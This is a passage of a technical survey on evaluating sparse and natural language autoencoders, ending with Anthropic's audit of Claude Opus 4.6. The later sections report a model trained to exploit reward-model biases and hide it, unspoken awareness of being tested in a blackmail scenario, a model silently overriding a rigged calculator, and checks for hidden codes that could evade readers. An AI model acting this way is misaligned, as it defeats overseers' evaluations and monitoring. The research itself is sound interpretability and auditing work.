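Not every published SAE has this problem. For Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalise activations, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2 to 5 percent above the total. For the Qwen Scope SAEs, it is typically about 99 times the total, but about 1.03 times when extreme activations are excluded.

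The random controls need the same check. On Delisle and Tan's data, a code that rebuilt only the dominant direction of Gemma-2-2B would have an FVE of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 of Korznikov and colleagues' near-random decoder. The match could be a coincidence, because Korznikov and colleagues used different texts and a nearby layer, where the direction may carry less of the variance. Scoring the remaining variance separately would show whether the decoder rebuilds more than the dominant direction.

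### A text detector with lower error and worse results

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two sets of SAEs on telling AI-generated text from human writing. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector, then trained one set on the detector's activations and the other on the original model's, using the same texts. A simple classifier then used each set's latents to decide whether a text was AI-generated. The table gives the AUROC on texts like those in training and on two collections of unfamiliar texts.

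| SAEs trained on | FVU | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts (COLING) | Unfamiliar texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11–15% | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 3–5% | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

The detector's SAEs had about a third of the other set's error and used fewer latents, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar texts. The detector itself scored only 0.856 on the unfamiliar COLING texts, so its SAEs reproduced a weakness it already had. The two sets also reconstruct different activations, so their errors aren't directly comparable. The study therefore shows that a low error doesn't indicate whether the activations contain what a task requires, but it doesn't show that reducing an SAE's error on a fixed model makes the SAE less useful.

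### The case for using sparse autoencoders anyway

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs. Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned. The null tests undermine the inference that features are real because the average score is good, but a claim about a particular latent can still stand if it has its own evidence.

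Dugan and colleagues make such a case for their detectors. Detection was suspiciously easy on AI-written peer reviews, and one influential latent there responded to double colons after bold section headings. It was active in 54,293 AI-written reviews and 11 human ones. An auditor can confirm this pattern in the texts and decide whether a detector should rely on it, regardless of the SAE's reconstruction error.

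They also tested whether the descriptions were accurate enough to predict the classifier's behaviour. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then compared the change in the classifier's decision with the corresponding latent's estimated importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general texts. This supports the descriptions as explanations of the classifier built on the latents, but it is weaker evidence about the fine-tuned detector, which may represent the same properties differently.

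Delisle and Tan compared selected latents with random ones. They edited five latents to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed from singular to plural or back. An edit counted as a success only if changing another noun had no such effect. On Pythia-1.4B, latents chosen by the ordinary importance ranking never succeeded, but those chosen by a ranking that accounted for the dominant direction succeeded 32 to 38 percent of the time. The success rate was about 64 percent on Gemma-2-2B with either ranking, and zero on Pythia-160M. Random latents from the same SAEs never succeeded on any model, so the choice of latents mattered. Repeating the edits with a frozen or near-random dictionary would be a harder test, because the near-random decoder had matched the fully trained one at changing facts about cities.

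## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The later layers of a language model compute its predictions from the activation. If they make the same predictions when given the reconstruction instead, the reconstruction must contain the information needed for those predictions. This standard is called behavioural faithfulness, and testing it requires no labels. Unlike reconstruction error, the test can also reveal the loss of a direction that has little variance but affects the model's predictions.

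### The splice test

Researchers run the model on a text up to a chosen layer, replace the activation at every position with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. They then compare this spliced model's probabilities for every possible next token with the original model's.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal gave Llama-3-8B a short deduction to complete. Its premises implied that a violinist named Mira is never completely silent on stage, and the text stopped just before the word "silent". The original model predicted "silent". It still did so with a reconstruction spliced in at layer 24, but it predicted an exclamation mark with one spliced in at layer 12.

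Most researchers score the test by the cross-entropy loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. *Loss recovered* compares the spliced model's loss with two others. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

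where L_zero is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

Loss recovered can be high even when the reconstruction does serious damage, because zeros are such a poor replacement. Suppose the original loss is 3 bits, the loss with zeros is 12 and the spliced loss is 3.9. Loss recovered is then 90 percent. Each extra bit of loss halves the probability the model gives the correct token, so the 0.9-bit increase typically cuts that probability by almost half.

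The loss also ignores how the model spreads probability over the other tokens. Suppose the original model gives 0.5 to "contract", 0.4 to "agreement" and 0.1 to "treaty", and the spliced model swaps the last two. If the text continues with "contract", both models have the same loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y))

In this example it is 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 bits. It is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every token.

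The splice test is stricter in one respect than training a probe on the reconstructions, because a probe can adapt to them while the model's later layers stay fixed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves guarantees for classifiers refitted to the reconstructions, but warns that these guarantees do not show that the model's own frozen layers can use the reconstructions.

Passing the test still doesn't show that an SAE has learned the model's features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran it on their random controls, the frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder versions did only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs on both loss and KL divergence. The near-random decoder closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, which could rebuild each activation perfectly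 from a single latent. It would pass any splice test but would be a lookup table that explains nothing. In the paper's comparison of more than 200 SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures and much better at separating concepts.

### Errors of the same size can do different damage

Google's Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of SAEs trained at three places in each layer of the Gemma 3 models: the activation and the outputs of the two components that add to it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that the FVU is roughly the same at all three, but splicing at the activation consistently raises the loss more than splicing at either output. This is probably because the activation sums everything the earlier layers have contributed, whereas each component's output is only one contribution.

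The effect of a reconstruction error on the model depends on the error's direction as well as its size. An experiment on GPT-2 Small in early 2024 compared SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, and the gap appeared at every layer. This suggested that SAEs systematically discard information the model needs, and that reducing their error further might not help.

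The gap depends largely on the choice of random vectors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced it but argued that the comparison was unfair. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector drawn evenly from all directions mostly misses the high-variance ones. They instead used the difference between two real activations other than the one under test, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. They also tried the difference between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. At layer 6, both changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's error did. At other layers, they generally matched the error's effect more closely than the original baseline did, though how closely varied considerably.

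SAE errors are therefore more harmful than their size alone would suggest, though not unusually harmful for errors that resemble real activations. Squared distance doesn't measure this extra harm.

One can also train an SAE to do well on the splice test by adding the KL divergence to its training loss. Lee and Heimersheim note that such end-to-end SAEs generally have a high reconstruction error but a low KL divergence, and that they may send the computation along a different path through the later layers. An auditor could then be studying a path that the original model doesn't take.

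### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the activation partly predicts an SAE's error, so the error is not pure noise. Using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map from each activation to its error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A similar fit to the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 percent.

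Missing features would produce errors of this kind. If an SAE has no latent for a feature with direction f and strength a, its error includes the vector af. If f is nearly orthogonal to the other active features, projecting the activation onto f gives roughly a, so a linear map can predict this part of the error. A wider SAE might learn the feature and remove this part of the error.

The remaining, nonlinear part of the error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the SAEs grew wider with the number of active latents held fixed. In other layers, it fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that the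 nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that an SAE has not yet learned than the linear part does.

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and put the result into the model, the loss recovered was roughly proportional to the size of that part. Searching more thoroughly for the best code, with the dictionary fixed, reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Something that affects the model's predictions therefore remains outside the latents, and it is not clear that wider SAEs will capture it. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an auditor can't treat a second SAE of a different size as an independent check.

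Part of the error comes from how SAEs allocate their latents. Delisle and Tan looked at tokens with extremely large activations in three models. On these tokens, about 63 of the 64 latents an SAE could use pointed at least partly along the dominant direction, which left almost none to represent anything else. Handling that direction separately reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44 percent with the same number of latents.

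### A certificate for predictive behaviour

The splice test gives an average over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turn it into a certificate for the whole distribution of texts. They write M for the original model and R for the average loss over the distribution, and prove that

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

The terms on the right are as follows:

- R(proxy) is the average loss of the spliced model when the SAE may use only latents from a fixed pool.
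- ε is the reconstruction loss gap. For each text, one takes the absolute difference between the losses of the original model and the spliced model with all latents available, and then averages over texts.
- η is the probability that the SAE needs a latent outside the pool.
- Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses.

The proof has two steps. First, the original model's loss on a text exceeds the spliced model's loss by at most the absolute difference between them, which gives the term ε. Second, restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing if the pool contains every latent the SAE uses on that text, and otherwise changes the loss by at most Δ, which gives the term Δη.

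Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a model can assign the correct token a probability close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore mix each prediction with uniform guessing in equal parts. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this keeps the loss between 1 and 17.97 bits, so Δ is 16.97. Uniform guessing alone also has a loss of 16.97 bits, and the certificate counts as informative if the bound is below that.

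Nobody can measure the averages over the whole distribution, so one estimates them from N held-out texts and adds margins from Hoeffding's inequality. With hats for the estimates, the bound becomes

R(M) ≤ R̂(proxy) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The three estimates share the allowed risk of failure equally, which is why δ appears divided by 3 (and by 6 for ε, where the inequality used covers errors in both directions).

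The method needs two separate sets of text. The pool consists of every latent that is among the 64 strongest at any position in the calibration set, which has 2.24 million tokens. The estimates are then computed on the evaluation set. A pool built from the evaluation set would contain every latent used there, so η̂ would be zero whatever the true rate. The spliced model would also depend on the evaluation texts, so Hoeffding's inequality would no longer apply.

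At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the pool contained 130,700 of the SAE's 131,072 latents. With 10,000 evaluation texts and δ = 0.05, the bound was

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 = 7.92 bits

where the last number combines the sampling margins. This is far below 16.97. Most of the bound is the proxy's loss, and collecting more evaluation texts could reduce it by at most 0.75 bits.

The amount of calibration text mattered much more. With an eighth as much, the pool lacked a needed latent on 25 percent of the evaluation texts instead of 0.3 percent, and the bound rose to 12.05 bits, even though the proxy's loss and the loss gap barely changed.

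### Layer by layer in Llama-3-8B

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated the measurement at eight layers. They also computed a stricter bound, replacing one of the sampling margins with a larger one that holds for every possible pool of the same size. An ordinary held-out certificate doesn't need the larger margin, and they use the stricter bound as a stress test. At layer 30, the stricter bound was 13.74 bits.

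The table shows the results in bits. The original model's loss was 5.29. "Lowest possible bound" is the value both bounds approach as the number of evaluation texts grows without limit. The last column gives the number of texts at which the stricter bound first fell below the loss from uniform guessing.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Loss gap | Same top prediction | Lowest possible bound | Texts needed |
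|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 | never |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0% | 25.24 | never |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 15% | 19.32 | never |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 | never |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 50% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

At layers 4 to 16, the lowest possible value is above 16.97, so neither bound can become informative there. Even at layer 30, the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original's a third of the time.

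These figures probably understate how good the SAEs are. To treat different models alike, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed each SAE 64 active latents, but the Llama SAEs normally use 192. At layer 30, raising the number of active latents from 16 to 128 reduced the number of texts needed for the stricter bound from about 774,000 to about 1,000.

### How errors grow through later layers

An early layer could fail because its reconstruction is poor or because the many layers after it magnify a small error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original and reconstructed activations through one further layer at a time and measured how far apart the results were.

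Both causes contributed. At layers 4 and 8, the reconstructions were already noticeably wrong, and the divergence grew sharply within one or two layers, eventually passing 11 bits. At layers 12 to 20, the divergence started lower but kept growing. At layers 24 to 30, it started low and grew little if at all. The number of remaining layers can't be the only cause, because then the divergence after one layer would have been about the same wherever the splice was made.

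This pattern did not hold in GPT-2 Small, where the main bound was nearly the same at every layer tested. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) offers a possible reason why depth need not be harmful. In two small Pythia models, training made individual layers more sensitive to small changes, but consecutive layers tended to stretch different directions, so the network as a whole magnified changes only moderately. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that the growth of a fairly large change depends on its direction, while extremely small changes grow at similar rates in every direction. SAE errors are large, so their direction should matter too. An auditor can't predict the damage at the output from the FVU at one layer, and has to run the rest of the model to measure it.

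### How much the certificate establishes

Uniform guessing is a very low bar for a language model. The bound also counts the damage from the reconstruction twice, once in the proxy's loss and again in the loss gap. If the pool covers every latent needed, the lowest possible bound is therefore about the original loss plus twice the gap. For Llama-3-8B it falls below uniform guessing whenever the gap is smaller than

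(16.97 − 5.29)/2 = 5.84 bits

A gap of that size means splicing in the reconstruction typically makes the correct token about 57 times less likely. Layer 16 had a gap of 5.45 bits and failed only because its pool lacked a needed latent on 5 percent of the texts.

An informative bound does not ensure that the spliced model can do what the original does. At layer 20, the stricter bound needed 450,000 texts, but the main bound would need only about 300 with the same measured averages. Yet the spliced model shares the original's top prediction just 36 percent of the time. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 63 percent for the original model and 25 percent for guessing. Splicing at layer 30 instead gave 58 percent. Accuracy on this and two other tests broadly rose with the layer, as expected from the certificate.

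Bounding the original model's loss does not require an SAE. Measuring the model directly on the same 10,000 texts gives a bound of 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, but say that only the bound through the SAE tests whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to certify the model.

An auditor can answer that question more directly with the loss gap than with the total. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap alone shows with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1.12 bits at layer 30 and 3.66 bits at layer 20. The auditor can then decide how large a gap is acceptable instead of comparing the total with uniform guessing. The same approach would work for the KL divergence, because mixing the predictions with uniform guessing also keeps the divergence between 0 and Δ.

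Any such bound is still an average over texts from one distribution, here 32-token pieces of English web text, so rare features hardly affect it, just as they hardly affect reconstruction error. In one check at layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal shrank the pool by about 17,000 latents by removing every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. Although 89 percent of the evaluation texts needed at least one latent outside the smaller pool, the proxy's loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The removed latents could have included one for a secret trigger phrase, and the average loss would not have revealed it.

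The certificate did rise, to 22.89 bits, because it adds the maximum penalty Δ for every text with a missing latent, however little that latent contributes. This makes it sensitive to latents missing from the pool, but only those the SAE has learned. If the SAE never learned a feature, there is no latent for that feature that could be missing, so η is unaffected.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tested whether it matters which latent carries which strength. They shuffled the latents' identities while keeping the number and strengths of active latents the same, and the loss gap grew substantially in all three models they studied. They point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might show the same effect. They write that "faithfulness" in their paper refers to predictive behaviour and "not to semantic or causal interpretability of individual features".

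Splicing can't supply that interpretation because the later layers receive only the reconstruction, not the code that produced it. In the rotation argument, the separate and mixed dictionaries for "French" and "law" rebuild every activation identically, so splicing in either one's reconstruction would produce the same predictions, loss recovered and KL divergence.

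## Text explanations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The code of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a short piece of text, so an auditor can read it without first working out what each latent stands for. The text contains claims, such as that the user's first language is Russian. An auditor can check some of these claims against the input, or edit one and see whether the model behaves differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three Anthropic models and used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

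### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. Its activations come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through and are scaled to length one. The second becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation into a description, and the third becomes the reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation.

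The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted at a placeholder where a word's vector would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It receives the description but not the original text or activation, and a learned linear map converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

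With h for the activation, V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, training minimises

error = E‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description sampled from V(h)

Plain copies of the target can't start learning this task, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the features of each text that a language model would rely on most to predict what comes next. One text, about a purge at the Korean court, broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and its summary mentioned that the name "Joseon" was incomplete. They then train the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives a fraction of variance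 explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

At this stage the verbalizer imitates Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses introduce unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists to the end of training.

The second stage drops the summaries and uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward for a description is −‖h − R(z)‖², or in practice a logarithmic version of it. If the verbalizer writes two descriptions of the same activation, with squared errors of 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely, even if the claims in the second are more accurate. A penalty also discourages large changes from how the verbalizer wrote earlier. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to rebuild h from the sampled descriptions.

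FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and the finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Training the NLA for Google's open model Gemma-3-27B from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE went up. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the input. It can't copy all of it, because the training activations come from texts longer than the limit on descriptions, but some explanations quote whole sentences. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable but don't make it true.

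### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can sometimes predict part of what an activation contains. For example, if a conversation makes the user's occupation obvious, the activations probably contain it, and a good explanation should mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tasks based on such predictions and scored the explanations at successive points in training.

Scores rose with FVE for all three models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). This is the best evidence that the reconstruction score is useful here, since training that rewarded only reconstruction also produced more informative text. Some gains were small, however. The Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83 to 86 percent on a classification task, so it already had most of its accuracy before it learned to reconstruct well.

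FVE was much less useful for comparing NLAs of different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. This comparison is hard to interpret because Opus 4.6 may represent more of the relevant information.

More training did not always make the verbalizer better at a related task either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four stages of training and taught each to answer questions about activations. The version trained only with the warm start sometimes beat versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning and had a higher FVE.

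### Looking for a hidden code

A high FVE could also come from a code that only the reconstructor can decode. The verbalizer might signal the topic through the order of its snippets, which a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations in ways that keep their meaning and measured how much FVE fell. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training.

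These results are evidence against a hidden code in the wording or order of the text. They are weaker evidence against a code in the choice of claims, because translating the text into French doesn't change its claims.

Condensing each explanation to two or three sentences also reduced FVE substantially, as did making it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. Both changes discard information, so the drops are not good evidence of a hidden code. They do show that an explanation that contradicts itself can give a better reconstruction than a more coherent version of the same text. The writing also got steadily worse during training. Informal experiments suggested that dropping the logarithm from the reward would make the text considerably clearer at the same FVE, so an NLA's FVE does not show how legible its explanations are.

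### Editing an explanation to change the model

Because the code is text, an auditor can change a claim in it and see how the model's behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line, before the model wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model usually went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme.

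They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the difference between the two, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the model. They added it to the original activation at that one position:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. Once α reached 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses made little sense.

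Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. The Opus 4.6 NLA may have been trained at a layer where the plan has less influence on the output.

The rhyme experiment has an obvious weakness, because pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the explanations mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations to describe even numbers as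 penalised and applied the resulting push at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push of the same kind. The edit contained no odd numbers for the model to copy.

This is better evidence that the explanation had picked up something the model uses. But the effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers in the first place, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

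### How often the explanations are wrong

NLAs make many false claims about the text the model has just read. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation and compare them with the document. The judge made occasional mistakes, but accuracy clearly depended on how specific a claim was:

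| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were at least related to the document. For example, one explanation named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle.

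The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, though an auditor might expect it to fall as reconstruction improved. FVE rose from 0.35 to 0.70 during the run, so the unexplained variance fell by more than half. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage fabrication, but it did not eliminate fabrication either.

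They also tried using the reconstructor to tell true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim, rebuilt the activation from the rest, and measured how much the error grew. Deleting a claim unrelated to the activation should make little difference. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims raised it more than deleting irrelevant ones. In individual transcripts, the pattern was too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on any single claim.

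The check can fail because the change in error measures how much a claim helps the reconstructor given the rest of the explanation, not whether the claim is true. A false claim can help a great deal. Suppose a document is about the Joseon court and the explanation wrongly states that it mentions King Sejong. The claim still indicates that the topic is Korean royal history, so deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. If the explanation makes a true point twice, deleting one instance may barely change the error.

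Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations at the last ten positions of each document and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations share most of their context, so agreement among their explanations is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

All these figures concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Readers have no such text for checking a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, warns that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way. Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their themes and try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

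### Why Claude answered in Russian

The audit's clearest success concerned a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka but was written entirely in English.

The explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted how often the explanations named each language in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and almost never named other foreign languages. An NLA that invented languages at random would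 not have produced this pattern.

This suggested that someone might have translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

The data were independent evidence because they existed whether or not the NLA was right. The NLA was trained using reconstruction error, and its explanations helped show where to look, but reconstruction error could not have confirmed that those explanations were correct. If the NLA had invented a native language in these five conversations, the average error would hardly have changed, just as it hardly changes when a rare feature is lost.

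In a second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual sparse autoencoder features contribute to an output, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed the tool's result.

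The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. An auditor who had read only the explanation at that position could have reached a much more alarming conclusion.

### Unspoken awareness of being in a test

Safety tests are meant to show how a model will behave in real use, so they are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the explanation of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario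 designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the explanation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them.

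No training data could confirm these readings, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers instead changed how much a situation looked like a test, in three ways, and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction:

1. *Tests against real use.* On 10 of 16 evaluations, the measure flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic gives rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to share them, the rate was below 1 percent. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
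2. *Steering.* The researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing and activations on a matched prompt. Adding this direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
3. *Realistic rewrites.* Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

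Each comparison has a weakness. Test prompts differ from ordinary ones in topic and format, and rewriting them changes the text as well. The verbalizer might infer from an activation about a chemistry problem that the problem comes from an exam, even if the target model drew no such conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences like this that go beyond what an activation contains.

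Steering provides stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same. Adding the direction shows only that the NLA can detect it once it has been added. Subtracting it is more informative, because the measure could fall only if something along that direction had contributed to the original readings.

The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many positions are sampled. If 0.5 percent of a transcript's positions have an explanation that refers to a test, a random sample of 50 positions will include at least one of them about 22 percent of the time, and a sample of 500 will about 92 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

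The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written statements did, partly because it covered only 50 positions in a response of several thousand tokens. But even next to the words in which the model voiced its suspicion, the explanations did not mention a test. If no explanation mentions a test, an auditor can't take that as evidence that the model believed the scenario.

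### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The training documents described a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 of these biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. A Claude model acting as the auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the Haiku model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

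Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

The researchers trained the NLA only on general text, but they built it from copies of the target, which had been trained on the planted documents, so it could draw on knowledge in the target's weights. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models and would have missed the explanation the auditor needed.

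The result is encouraging, but more than four in five audits still failed. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. They finalized the new scheme by checking it against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then applied it unchanged to every run.

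### Anthropic's view in December 2026

The compute that NLAs require was another obstacle. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

By December, Anthropic had more reason to want such monitoring. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less and less about what it is doing. Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models now use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

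## False explanations that reconstruct well

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is rewarded in training for reconstruction, with no check on whether its explanations are true. Experiments on small open models show that explanations can be almost entirely false and still reconstruct well.

### Why a false claim can cost nothing

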